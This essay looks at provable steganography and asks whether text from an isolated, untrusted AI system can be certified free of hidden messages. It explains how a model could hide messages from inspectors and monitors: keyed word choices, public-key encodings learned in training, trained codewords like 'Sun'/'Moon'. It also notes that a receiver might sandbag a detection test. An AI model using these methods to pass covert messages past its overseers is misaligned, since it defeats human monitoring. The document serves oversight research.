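# Provably secure steganography and whether AI-written text can be certified free of hidden messages

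## An isolated AI system whose text people read

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, such as a picture, a sound recording or a page of prose, so that other people do not notice the message. *On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) repeats Herodotus's story of a warning about Xerxes that reached the Greeks hidden under the wax of a writing tablet. For most of its history, steganography consisted of tricks for hiding messages and tricks for finding them, but since the 1980s cryptographers have given it definitions and proofs.

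Suppose a laboratory runs an AI system that it does not fully trust on a machine with no network connection. The system has no tools (it cannot run programs or call outside services), and its only output is text, which people read. An assessor must judge whether that text can carry hidden messages to its readers. A text that carries a hidden message is called a stegotext, and an innocent one is called a covertext. The assessor wants to certify that every text leaving the machine is a covertext, or at least that any message hidden in it no longer gets through.

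### What a proof of isolation covers

It may be possible to prove, or nearly prove, that the system is isolated. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues give a machine-checked proof about the 8,830 lines of C code in an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls which other programs can reach which parts of memory. An administrator divides the machine into partitions and sets a policy on which partitions may send information to which others. The proof shows that information moves between partitions only as the policy allows, even if all the software inside them is malicious and working together. It assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. It doesn't cover signals carried by small differences in timing, which Murray and colleagues think engineers can reduce but not fully eliminate on ordinary hardware.

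The assessor's difficulty remains even if all those assumptions hold, because any useful policy permits some flow of information. In an example from Murray and colleagues, one partition may send to another. The theorem rules out any flow back but doesn't limit what travels in the permitted direction. If the AI system is in the sending partition and a printer is in the receiving one, the proof establishes, within the limits of its assumptions, that text is the only way out, but not whether that text carries a hidden message.

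Computer scientists have known about this gap since at least 1973, when Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* described a customer who gives confidential data to a service program and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. A program that never calls any other program cannot leak, but Lampson thought that rule quite impractical. For example, the owner has to receive a bill, and the program can encode the customer's data in it. Restricting the bill's form reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To eliminate the leak, Lampson proposed that the customer determine the bill and the service only accept or reject it. That remedy seems unlikely to work for an AI system's memo, because a reader who could determine the memo in advance would not need the system.

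Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that whether a leak of a few bits is tolerable depends on the sender. An ordinary billing program does not select which fragments of a customer's record it leaks. A sender that can reason, and that shares enough background knowledge with its receiver, can use every available bit to convey the most damaging fact it has. In the extreme case, one bit is enough, for example to reveal whether someone is likely to default on a loan.

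The same gap appears in AI safety research on "oracles", AI systems that can only answer questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through its answers, and *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) identifies the user as its only means of influence. The main worry in that literature is manipulation, in which the visible content of an answer deceives or persuades the reader. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) adds the worry that a sufficiently clever system asked for images might hide messages in them, and it recommends great care even with log files and metrics once a system is intelligent enough. Manipulation and hidden messages call for different checks, because a reader can at least dispute what a misleading memo says, but a memo can carry a hidden message even when every sentence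 in it is true and useful.

One way to close the remaining path is to confine the reader as well. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes a box in which the human operator sits inside a glass chamber, surrounded by near-vacuum, two layers of concrete and a Faraday cage. Opening the door ends the session. The assessor's readers are not confined this way, and after reading the memo they forward it, quote it and act on it.

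### The prisoners' problem

The modern theory of steganography begins with a story that Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, told in 1983. Two accomplices, usually named Alice and Bob, are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. They can write to each other, but the warden reads every letter. If he finds anything in code, he will put them both in solitary confinement. So they must hide the plan in letters that look like ordinary prison correspondence. In Simmons's version, the warden lets the letters through because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery.

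Encryption alone does not help Alice and Bob. It hides the content of a letter, but anyone can see that the letter is encrypted, and in this prison that is enough for them to fail. Steganography hides the fact that there is a message. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a British police force that encrypted its radio traffic and found that criminals reacted to the presence of encrypted signals nearby without needing to understand them. An AI system that printed a block of random-looking characters in the middle of a memo would likewise alert readers, even if they couldn't decode it. Senders often encrypt a message first and then hide the result.

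According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons also used the prison as a cover story to interest academics in a then-classified arms control problem. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the problem to 1978, when the United States was considering a scheme that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The scheme's messages needed digital signatures so that the Soviet side could be confident they were genuine, and those signatures turned out to have room for a covert channel.

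Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains the trick with a one-bit example. A sensor sends encrypted reports, and the host country holds a decryption key so that it can check each report before passing it on. The sender holds two secret encryption keys, so each report has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same report, but the host believes there is only one. The sender uses one key to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The host decrypts, finds the report it expected and concludes that nothing is hidden in it, which Simmons calls "technically speaking" true. The receiver knows both encryption keys and reads the bit by working out which one the sender used.

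A sender can hide a bit by choosing between two phrasings with the same content, and nearly every sentence allows such a choice. In a memo to a manager, "the shipment arrived late" and "the delivery was late" mean the same thing, but a writer who picks between them by prior arrangement sends one bit to anyone who knows the arrangement. Reading the memo more carefully for its content will not reveal the bit.

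### Inspectors and rewriters

A warden can be an inspector or a rewriter. An inspector, called a "passive warden" in the technical literature, examines the text and passes it or flags it, but never changes it. A rewriter, or "active warden", changes the text before it reaches the reader. Patuck and Hernandez-Castro (2013), in *Steganography using the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP)*, stress that the active warden alters everything that passes, whether or not it looks suspicious.

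Wartime censors both looked for hidden messages and altered text to destroy them. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, is the main source for the definitions below. It describes Second World War censors who looked for suspicious mail and prosecuted its senders. They also crossed out long strings of digits, and in many cases deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random in case they held a hidden message. Anderson and Petitcolas relate that other censors removed the X's that lovers put at the end of letters, moved the hands of watches in the post and reworded telegrams. One censor is supposed to have changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and to have received the reply "is father dead or deceased?" Patuck and Hernandez-Castro call this a legend, and it may well be one, but it shows how rewriting works. The substitution kept the news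 but destroyed whatever the choice of word was meant to convey.

The inspector has to tell stegotexts from covertexts, and both missed messages and false alarms do harm. The rewriter does not have to detect anything, but it alters the text that every innocent reader gets, and the assessor must then determine how much of a hidden message could survive the alteration.

### Keys and cover distributions

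The simplest hiding methods fail as soon as the warden learns them. Hopper and colleagues mention, for example, the wartime trick of spelling out a message in the first character of each sentence, which a censor who knows the trick can check for by hand. Cryptographers therefore follow a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, which is to assume that the opponent knows the method and let security depend only on a secret key. A keyed reader has this key, and a keyless reader, such as the inspector, does not.

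A shared key can make the word choices that carry a hidden message look random. Suppose Alice's letters contain many places where she could write either "begin" or "start", and she and Bob share a long list of coin flips as their key. If the next flip on the list is heads, "begin" means 0 and "start" means 1. If it is tails, the meanings swap. Bob uses the list to read the message. A warden who knows the method but doesn't have the list sees the two words appear at random, each half the time.

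Even so, the warden may catch Alice. If she normally writes "begin" nine times out of ten, a patient warden can detect an even split by counting. The method's security therefore depends on how innocent letters look, and the theory needs an exact description of that. This description is the cover distribution, the probabilities with which innocent texts would appear in a given context. Hopper and colleagues call it the channel. They let each probability depend on everything sent before, because real communication is ordered. Packets on a computer network, for instance, carry sequence numbers that go up by one, and a sender who transmitted only odd-numbered packets would soon attract attention. A language model similarly assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far.

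Hopper and colleagues also let the inspector, or warden, draw as many sample covertexts as time allows and even look up the exact probability of a particular text. A hiding method that withstands this warden therefore works even against an inspector who knows what normal writing looks like.

### Two measures of entropy

A sender can hide something only where an innocent writer would have had a choice, and entropy measures how much choice there is. For a distribution D that gives each text d the probability P(d), two versions matter:

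- Shannon entropy: H(D) = −Σ P(d) log₂ P(d), the average of −log₂ P(d) over all the texts.
- Min-entropy: H∞(D) = −log₂ of the largest P(d), which looks only at the likeliest text.

Shannon entropy and min-entropy both equal one bit for a fair coin, but they differ when one outcome is much more likely than the others. For example, a system that checks a company's accounts might reply "No problems found" half the time and otherwise produce one of 2^20 (about a million) equally likely reports. Each report then has probability 2^-21. The Shannon entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × 21 = 11 bits, which suggests plenty of room for hiding. The min-entropy is 1 bit, because the most likely reply has probability one half. A sender that avoided this reply to gain more room would give itself away, because an innocent system would produce it half the time.

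Min-entropy is the cautious measure to use when a guarantee must hold for every text rather than on average. If a distribution has min-entropy h, no text in it has a probability above 2^-h. Hopper and colleagues therefore use min-entropy to state their requirement on the cover distribution, which is that the conversation must always have some real alternative to the most likely continuation.

### Advantage and the limits of computation

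An inspector's success also needs a measure, and the detection rate alone will not do, because an inspector who flags every text catches every stegotext. The standard measure is the advantage, the difference between the rates at which the inspector flags stegotexts and covertexts:

Advantage = | P(flag, given a stegotext) − P(flag, given a covertext) |

An inspector who flags 7% of stegotexts and 5% of covertexts has an advantage of 0.02, and one who flags everything has an advantage of zero. Over thousands of memos from the same source, even an advantage of 0.02 lets an inspector tell with near certainty whether that source is hiding messages.

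Given unlimited time, an inspector could often try every possible key, but a 128-bit key would take up to 2^128 attempts, far more than any real computer could make. Cryptographers therefore consider only efficient inspectors, whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the key. They call an advantage negligible if, as the key gets longer, it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the key's length. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. Hidden messages are undetectable if stegotexts and covertexts are computationally indistinguishable to anyone without the key. The two kinds of text may still differ, as long as no efficient inspector without the key can gain more than a negligible advantage from the difference.

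Alice and Bob's list of coin flips was as long as their correspondence, which made it awkward to share in secret. They can replace it with a short key by using a pseudorandom function, which is a family of functions, one for each key. Anyone with the key can compute the corresponding function quickly. Someone without the key can choose inputs and see the outputs, but still has only a negligible advantage in telling the function from one that returns fresh coin flips for every new input. If Alice and Bob share a 128-bit key and each apply the function to 1, 2, 3 and so on, they get the same apparent coin flips, as many as they need.

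Whether such functions exist is an open question. Hopper and colleagues note that they exist if and only if one-way functions do, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, because a computer can do it quickly but nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. No one has proved that any function is one-way, but much of the cryptography in daily use would fail if none were. That one-way functions exist is the "standard assumption" under which Hopper and colleagues prove that undetectable hidden messages are possible, given access to samples from a suitable cover distribution.

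### A memo to calculate with

Suppose the system being assessed writes a 400-token memo. In that context, the cover distribution over whole memos has 400 bits of min-entropy, so no exact text has a probability above 2^-400. That averages one bit per token, though in a real memo the amount would vary, with almost none in the middle of a stock phrase and a good deal at the start of a sentence.

We can then group the memos that mean the same thing and add up the probabilities in each group. In the example, the most likely meaning has a total probability of 2^-20, or about one in a million. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them on an actual system. For a real system, we would have to justify both the min-entropy and the decision about which memos mean the same thing.

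## Stating what the certificate claims, and about which readers

Before checking anything, the assessor has to decide what the certificate will claim about the memo. There are at least three candidates, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- The clean-text claim: this memo contains no hidden message.
- The baseline claim: the system writes as an honest writer in its place would.
- The capacity claim: at most b bits can pass from the system to its readers through this channel.

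Most readers would probably want the clean-text claim, because they have one memo and want to know whether they can safely forward it. But that claim has no definite meaning until the assessor adds much more detail.

### Any text can hold any message

Suppose the memo opens with "The shipment arrived late because the port closed." Anyone can read eight bits off this sentence by counting the letters in each word and writing 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. The counts are 3, 8, 7, 4, 7, 3, 4 and 6, so the bits are 10101100.

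Exclusive-or, written ⊕, compares two strings of bits and gives 0 wherever they agree and 1 wherever they differ, so a string combined with itself gives all zeros. Suppose a reader combines the text's eight bits, t, with an eight-bit key, k, and takes the result as the message. For any eight-bit message m, the key k = t ⊕ m makes the text decode to m, because t ⊕ k = t ⊕ t ⊕ m = m.

In ASCII, a standard computer code for characters, the letter Y is 01011001 and the letter N is 01001110. The sentence about the shipment can mean either:

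| Bits from the text | Key | Result | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10101100 | 11110101 | 01011001 | Y |
| 10101100 | 11100010 | 01001110 | N |

Each of the 256 possible keys gives a different one of the 256 possible eight-bit messages. So this sentence, like any other text with at least eight words, contains every eight-bit message under some key. The clean-text claim is therefore false of practically every memo if it means that no key yields a message, and the assessor has to name the key if it means that one particular key yields none.

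These keys were worked out from the finished text, so the message came from the key rather than from the writer, and an accuser could convict any innocent writer this way. Real accomplices would fix their key before writing. If a random key existed beforehand but the writer didn't use it, the sentence would decode to a given letter with probability 1/256, whereas if the writer used the key to choose the words, the probability would be close to 1. But the probabilities differ because of how the sentence was written, and the same eight words could be written either way.

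We can partly rescue the clean-text claim for long messages. Suppose a 128-bit key turns a memo into 1,000 bits that spell out 125 characters of sensible English. Even if 2^250 of the 2^1000 possible strings make sense, the chance that any of the 2^128 keys would extract such a string from an innocent memo is about 2^-622. Finding such a key would therefore be excellent evidence of a hidden message. So we could call a text clean if no short key, used with any method on an agreed list, yields a long intelligible message. But the assessor can't search 2^128 keys, and the definition ignores short messages. These can matter, as in Schroeder de Witt's loan example, where one bit reveals a likely default.

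In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that any measure of steganography needs a baseline for what information is easily accessible, because without one the question of whether a signal contains hidden information is ill-defined.

### What the other two claims require

Cleanness is a property of the process that produced the text, together with the secrets that the writer and readers hold. In the eight-bit example, suppose that the eight bits in innocent memos behave like fair coin flips, and that a sender with a fresh random key k chooses words so that t = m ⊕ k. The key makes the choices look random, as with Alice and Bob's list of coin flips, so the text alone doesn't distinguish the sender's memo from an innocent one. For someone who also has k, innocent memos decode to a random byte, while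 the sender's memos always decode to m.

The assessor therefore has to state which readers the baseline claim covers. If the claim is only that no efficient inspector without the key can tell the system's memos from an honest writer's, then a system that sends undetectable hidden messages satisfies it. To exclude hidden messages, the claim must also hold for readers who have whatever secrets the system has used, and the assessor usually has no list of those secrets.

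The capacity claim requires no such list. If a defence leaves only 16 possible outputs, a reader can draw at most 16 different conclusions from them, which is four bits, whatever key the reader holds and whatever the system intends. The claim is weaker in one respect, because it limits how much information can pass, but the system could still use all of that capacity to collude. A system that can print only "approve" or "reject" satisfies the capacity claim with b = 1, but may still choose between them for a dishonest reason. Conversely, an honest system that is free to choose its wording might satisfy the baseline claim and have room for hundreds of bits that it never uses.

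### Readers without the key

Most people who read the memo will have no key. If a hidden message is undetectable, it can't meaningfully affect these readers, even in ways they don't notice, and the proof is short.

Suppose that managers approve a request 30% of the time after reading covertexts and 31% of the time after reading stegotexts. An inspector could show each text to such a manager and flag the text whenever the manager approves. This inspector has an advantage of 0.01, which is far from negligible, so the messages were not undetectable after all. The same argument works for any response E that someone could observe:

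| P(E, given a stegotext) − P(E, given a covertext) | = the advantage of an inspector who flags a text when E happens

If hidden messages are undetectable, the right-hand side is negligible for every efficient keyless reader, so the left-hand side is too. Such a reader is in effect another test that the stegotext has to pass.

The argument treats people as efficient readers, which seems safe because we don't expect a manager reading a memo to break modern encryption. It also requires that the reader has no key at any stage. A manager who forwards the memo to someone with the key and then takes that person's advice may well behave differently because of the hidden message. The argument covers only undetectable messages. A code that filled a memo with odd words could confuse or irritate readers who didn't know it was there.

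Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, use the same reasoning to show that an undetectable watermark does not reduce the quality of a model's output. A watermark is a hidden mark in that output that a detector with the key can recognise, for example to check whether a student's essay came from the model. Earlier watermarks noticeably changed the distribution of the model's texts, so they might have made the writing worse. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Christ and colleagues construct a watermark for any language model that stays undetectable even when the inspector can send any prompts to both the watermarked model and the original. If the watermarked model wrote worse essays, a judge of essays could tell the two models apart, which would contradict undetectability, so the quality must be the same.

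Christ and colleagues add the condition that the definition of quality must not depend on the key. A critic who used the key to mark down every watermarked essay would notice a difference. The key must be secret for the same reason, since anyone who could run the detector could use it to tell the two models apart. An owner who later publishes the key gives up undetectability, but the essays remain just as good for everyone who judges them without the key.

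The watermark is a useful example for the assessor because it is a hidden message that carries a single fact, that the text came from this model. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in the full version of the same paper, note that applying Hopper and colleagues' definition of secure steganography to watermarks gives undetectability. They add that the steganographic schemes they know of need assumptions about the entropy of the cover distribution. The watermark remains undetectable even when a prompt has only one possible answer, because the model then gives that answer unmarked.

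Christ and colleagues measure how much room an output offers for a hidden mark by its empirical entropy, −log₂ P(x), where P(x) is the probability that the model gives the output x in response to the prompt. In the accounts system described earlier, this is 1 bit for "No problems found" and 21 bits for any one report. They prove that no undetectable scheme can mark outputs whose empirical entropy is very low, because an inspector would notice the change in their frequency. Because P(x) depends on the prompt, an assessor who has only the text generally can't calculate it, and so can't tell how much room the text offers for a hidden mark.

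None of this protects a reader without the key from what the memo openly tells them. The argument compares stegotexts with covertexts, so if the honest baseline includes flattering or slanted memos, the stegotexts will include them at almost the same rate. An assessor who chooses such a baseline will therefore pass a system with the same slant. If the system slants its memos noticeably more than the baseline does, the baseline claim is false, and an inspector could in principle discover that.

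### Where a key could come from

Only a reader with a key can recover a hidden message, so the assessor should ask how anyone could have obtained one. The most obvious source is a secret that predates the system's isolation. A developer might have put one into the training data, or a second copy of the model, running elsewhere, might share associations that nobody else knows about. The secret doesn't need to look like a cryptographic key. In an experiment by Anwar and colleagues, models keeping track of a coin learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and this small codebook served as a key.

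An assessor can't exclude keys just by controlling everything that the system and its readers have ever exchanged, because public-key cryptography doesn't require a prior shared secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with a recipient's public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. *Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004) gave the first definitions and proofs for hiding messages in this way between parties who have never met. Its example is a government employee who wants to leak a story to a reporter. The reporter can publish a public key every day without arousing suspicion, and the employee doesn't need to publish anything. An isolated AI system that had seen the reporter's key in its training data would be in the employee's position.

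The inspector in this setting also knows the public key and the method. It helps to see why that isn't enough. Let f be a public rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each passage, like the odd and even letter counts, and suppose that in innocent text the probability of 0 is within ε of one half. The sender encrypts the message with a scheme whose output looks like random bits to anyone without the private key. The sender then selects ordinary passages to which f assigns those bits. The inspector can apply f and read off the same bits, but can't do anything with them. Von Ahn and Hopper prove that, for a message that takes up ℓ bits after encryption,

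inspector's advantage ≤ (best advantage at telling the encryption from random bits) + ℓ × ε

The proof starts with the case where the sender embeds truly random bits. The chosen passages then have almost the same distribution as innocent ones, with an error of at most ε per bit. The actual bits come from the encryption scheme. If that helped an inspector detect the message, the inspector could also tell the scheme's output from random bits, which the proof assumes no efficient inspector can do. With 1,000 bits and ε = 2^-40, for example, the ℓ × ε term is about one in a billion.

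Von Ahn and Hopper also show that two parties can agree on a shared key through messages that look like ordinary conversation. This requires traffic in both directions, which an isolated system has if its readers type replies. It also requires some way to tell the other party that the exchange is under way, though von Ahn and Hopper point out that the two can assume it is and check at the end. Their protocols protect only against detection, and von Ahn and Hopper stress that a warden can still disrupt the hidden message.

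### Limits on hiding without a shared secret

Public-key steganography is secure only against a warden with limited computing power. Von Ahn and Hopper note that if the warden's power is unlimited, secure steganography requires a shared secret. Suppose Alice wants to send either "yes" or "no" and has only Bob's public key. Her choice of text can depend on the public key and the message, but not on Bob's private key. If the texts for "yes" and the texts for "no" both had exactly the distribution of innocent letters, Bob could not tell them apart. So at least one of the two distributions must differ from that of innocent letters, and a warden with unlimited time can calculate the difference. A shared secret avoids this problem. In the exclusive-or example, the texts for Y and for N have the same distribution overall, but anyone who has the key can tell them apart.

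This theorem gives the assessor little reassurance, since no real inspector has unlimited time. It does show what the public-key method depends on. Von Ahn and Hopper's proofs rely on assumptions strong enough to imply public-key encryption, whereas hiding messages with a shared secret requires only one-way functions.

Horel, Park and colleagues (2018), in *How to Subvert Backdoored Encryption*, prove a different impossibility result that also applies to inspectors with ordinary computers. They imagine a government that reads all its citizens' messages. Two citizens who share no secret choose a method of hiding messages, including any public parameters. The government learns the method and only then decides what innocent communication will look like. They prove that for any such method and any k, there is a cover distribution with min-entropy k on which the method fails to hide a choice between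 even two messages.

Their proof supposes that Alice tosses a fair coin to choose between two messages, so the citizens' decoding rule gives each message about half the time on her stegotexts. If the stegotexts are undetectable, the rule must also give each message about half the time on covertexts, because otherwise the government could use the rule to detect stegotexts. Horel and colleagues then use a known theorem about random sequences of bits in which each bit's probability of being 1 always lies between δ and 1 − δ, whatever the earlier bits were. For any fixed rule with two possible results, there is such a sequence on which the rule gives the same result with probability at least 1 − δ. The government makes that sequence the cover distribution.

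For example, if δ = 0.1, each bit contributes at least −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits of min-entropy, so a letter of 1,000 bits has at least 150. Even with this much entropy available for hiding a message, the government can distinguish stegotexts from innocent letters with an advantage of about 0.4, because the decoding rule gives the same result on at least 90% of innocent letters and on only about 50% of stegotexts.

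The theorem gives a cover distribution for each method, but there need not be a single one that defeats all methods, so it does not show that an assessor can defeat hidden messages by prescribing a style of writing. The assessor doesn't know which method the system would use, and the system may be able to choose its method after learning how it is expected to write. Horel and colleagues say the theorem does not apply to two parties with a shared secret, or to parties who draw a random public seed after the government has fixed the cover distribution. For public keys, they require the method to work only for most randomly drawn key pairs, rather than for every pair that the government might have planned around.

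*How to Subvert Backdoored Encryption* considers a government that makes everyone use a particular encryption scheme, which is secure against outsiders but lets the government decrypt everything. It proves that, under a standard assumption about key exchange, two citizens who have never met can still send each other hidden messages that the government can't detect. So the fact that two parties shared no secret beforehand is weak grounds for assuming that no reader holds a key.

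### What counts as honest

The baseline claim compares the system's memos with those of an honest writer, so it needs a source of honest memos. Human memos are a poor choice because a model's writing differs from a person's in many innocent ways, and an inspector would flag all of them. Using the model's own usual output as the baseline avoids this problem, but it would pass a model that always writes in code. Suppose the model always writes "shipment" when the accounts are in order and "delivery" when they aren't. The baseline then contains the same code, so the system's memos have exactly the baseline distribution and every inspector has an advantage of zero.

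Anwar and colleagues describe the same circularity in the reasoning traces of language models, the text a model writes before it answers. To collect benign traces, we would first have to know which traces are steganographic, which is what we are trying to find out. Using another model's traces as the baseline may not work either, because normal reasoning varies a good deal between models and training procedures. In practice, researchers often ask another model whether a trace looks suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues argue that this produces both misses and false alarms, because hidden content can look entirely normal and strange text may be a harmless by-product of training.

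On an ordinary communication channel, such as a computer network, the equipment and its users determine the cover distribution, which gives an assessor a baseline. An AI system suspected of hiding messages largely determines the distribution itself, so the baseline has to come from another model. This could be one the assessor has independent reason to trust, or an earlier version of the same system from before the training that caused the worry. Either makes the baseline claim meaningful, but the certificate should name the model used, and the claim is only as reliable as the reasons for trusting that model.

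### Comparing readers instead of texts

People usually hide messages for a purpose, so a hidden message should help the intended reader do something. Anwar and colleagues therefore propose comparing how much the suspect text helps two readers, which removes the need for a baseline of innocent texts. One reader is the receiver, who may know the code. The other, whom they call the sentinel, is a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't know it.

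The method needs a task with a known right answer. Let X be the information that both readers start with, Y the right answer and Z the text under suspicion. A utility function u scores a reader's response, for example with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a class of readers V, let U_V(Y | X) be the highest average score that any reader in the class can achieve from X alone, and U_V(Y | X, Z) the highest with the text as well. The usable information in the text for that class is the improvement:

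I_V = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X)

This differs from Shannon's measure of information, because information that a reader can't extract counts for nothing. An encrypted report may determine the right answer completely and still have zero usable information for a reader without the key. The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's:

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel

Dividing Δ by I_receiver gives a normalised gap, 1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver. When the receiver's improvement and the gap are both positive, this is the fraction of the receiver's usable information that the sentinel can't extract.

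Suppose the task is to guess how a fair coin landed. Without the memo, the receiver and the sentinel are each right half the time. The memo uses "shipment" for heads and "delivery" for tails, so the receiver, who knows the code, is always right and gains 0.5. The memo also contains an open hint that lets anyone guess correctly 70% of the time, so the sentinel gains 0.2. The gap is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the normalised gap is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

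Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models they had trained to track a sequence of coin flips in code. One model used "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails, and its own traces raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. When the sentinel was a model trained without codewords, the normalised gap was 0.92. When the sentinel knew only "Sun" and "Moon", the traces raised its accuracy by 37 points and the normalised gap fell to 0.29. When identical models filled both roles, the gap was close to zero, as it should be. The researchers had taught the models these codes and kept them deliberately simple, so the experiment shows that the measure behaves sensibly, but not that it would find a code a model had devised for itself.

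The gap is attractive because it doesn't compare the distributions of stegotexts and covertexts, so it can reveal a message even when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on how useful the hidden information is rather than how many bits it takes up, so a single important bit can make the gap large.

However, the gap measures only what the sentinel can't read. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise English applicants' loan applications in a negative tone and Welsh applicants' in a positive one. Nationality decided the outcome in their data, and the summaries never mentioned it. Both the trained model and an untrained sentinel could predict the decision from the summary 88% of the time. There was no positive gap, because any capable reader could interpret the tone. The summaries were still biased and would have misled a person who relied on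 them.

The result also depends on the task and the sentinel. If the assessor tests whether a memo helps readers predict loan defaults and the hidden message is about something else, the gap will be near zero. A sentinel that is less able than the receiver can produce a gap even when the text contains no code, so Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels of different ability. A receiver that knows about the test might also underperform on purpose to close the gap.

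The assessor's case is harder still because the readers are unknown people. Anwar and colleagues set three conditions for using the method: the tester must be able to intercept the text and replay it to different readers, observe their responses in a controlled setting without irreversible effects, and see the effects within the test period. A model's reasoning trace meets these conditions fairly well, since the receiver is the model itself and a laboratory can run it repeatedly. A memo that circulates among people does not. The assessor doesn't know which of them, if any, holds a key or what that person would use the message for, and the person might not act on it for months. Recruiting stand-ins for the readers wouldn't help, because they would almost certainly have no key, so the test would compare two groups of keyless readers and find no gap.

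The assessor could instead use a copy of the system as the receiver. This would be worth doing because it might reveal a code that copies of the system share. But it would miss a message the system had encrypted with someone else's public key, because a fresh copy would have the memo and the public key but not the private key, and could read the message no better than the sentinel could.

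## Inspecting the text: what the theorem rules out

An assessor who wants evidence for the baseline claim will probably start by inspecting the memos. The inspector might be a person, a statistical test or another AI model, and might look at anything from word frequencies to punctuation. Nobody can try every possible inspection, so a run of results can't show that hidden messages are impossible to find or that the next one will be caught. Cryptographers have instead proved limits that apply to all inspectors.

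### Relative entropy

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats inspection as hypothesis testing. The inspector sees a text and has to decide whether it came from the distribution of covertexts or the distribution of stegotexts. Cachin measures how far apart the two are by their relative entropy. If the text x has probability P_C(x) as a covertext and P_S(x) as a stegotext, then

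D(C‖S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x))

Relative entropy is never negative. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and the hiding method is then perfectly secure.

Suppose Alice normally writes "begin" nine times out of ten and "start" otherwise, but uses each word half the time when she is hiding a message. The relative entropy of one choice is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. Relative entropies of independent choices add up, so a hundred choices give about 53 bits.

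The link to inspection is that an inspector turns each text into one of two results, a flag or a pass. Processing a text can never increase relative entropy, so the results can't differ more than the texts did. If the inspector flags a fraction α of covertexts and misses a fraction β of stegotexts, this gives

α log₂(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α) / β) ≤ D(C‖S)

For an inspector who never flags a covertext, α is zero and the inequality becomes β ≥ 2^-D. If the relative entropy D is 0.01 bits, that inspector must miss at least 99.3% of stegotexts. An inspector who accepts some false alarms does little better, because Pinsker's inequality limits the advantage to √(D × ln 2 / 2), or about 0.06 here. At 53 bits neither bound gives Alice any real protection, which is why a patient warden can catch her by counting. At zero bits every inspector has an advantage of zero, even with unlimited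 time.

Perfect security is possible. In the earlier exclusive-or example, a sender with a fresh random key produced exactly the distribution of innocent memos. But the key must be about as long as all the messages it protects. Hopper and colleagues object to the information-theoretic schemes for this reason and because their model of innocent communication is too simple. Cachin's construction assumes that all orderings of the covertexts are equally likely, which is not true of the sentences in a memo.

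*Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009) shows how to shorten the key. It starts with a steganographic version of the one-time pad, an encryption method that uses one random key bit for each message bit. It then uses a pseudorandom generator to expand a short shared seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. An inspector with unlimited time could try every seed, so the guarantee now covers only efficient inspectors.

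### An inspector who chooses the message

Hopper and colleagues define security against efficient inspectors as a game. The inspector is given a closed box that contains either the sender or a source of covertexts, and must work out which. In each round, the inspector picks a message and a history, which is the series of texts that supposedly came before. If the box contains the sender, it returns a stegotext that carries the message, using a random key fixed at the start. Otherwise, it ignores the message and returns a covertext of the same length. The inspector can play many rounds, choose each message based on earlier answers, and draw extra covertexts for comparison, before declaring what the box contains. The hiding method is undetectable if every efficient inspector is almost equally likely to declare "sender" whichever box it is given.

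This inspector knows the method, the cover distribution and even the hidden message, which is more than any real assessor would know. It lacks only the key. Suppose an assessor suspects that the system is leaking a particular customer's name. If the system's method meets the definition, knowing the name does not help the assessor find the memos that hide it. Because the game has many rounds, collecting more memos does not help either, as long as the total stays within what an efficient inspector could read.

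### One bit from two draws

Hopper and colleagues prove that undetectable methods exist by constructing one that sends a single bit. It is slow, but the proof is short enough to follow in full.

The sender and the reader share a key for a pseudorandom function F, which takes a counter and a text and returns 0 or 1. To send the bit m, the sender draws a text from the cover distribution. If F returns m for that text, the sender sends it. If not, the sender draws a second text and sends that one, whatever F returns for it. The reader applies F to the text received. The counter, which need not be secret, goes up by one after each bit.

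Now replace F with a truly random function, which in effect flips a fair coin for each new input. Let P(d) be the probability of the text d in the cover distribution. The sender can end up sending d in two ways:

- The first draw is d and its coin flip gives m. This has probability P(d) × ½.
- The first draw, whatever it was, gets the wrong bit, and the second draw is d. This has probability ½ × P(d), because the second draw doesn't depend on the first draw or on its coin flip.

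The total is ½P(d) + ½P(d) = P(d), so each text appears exactly as often as it would if the sender were hiding nothing.

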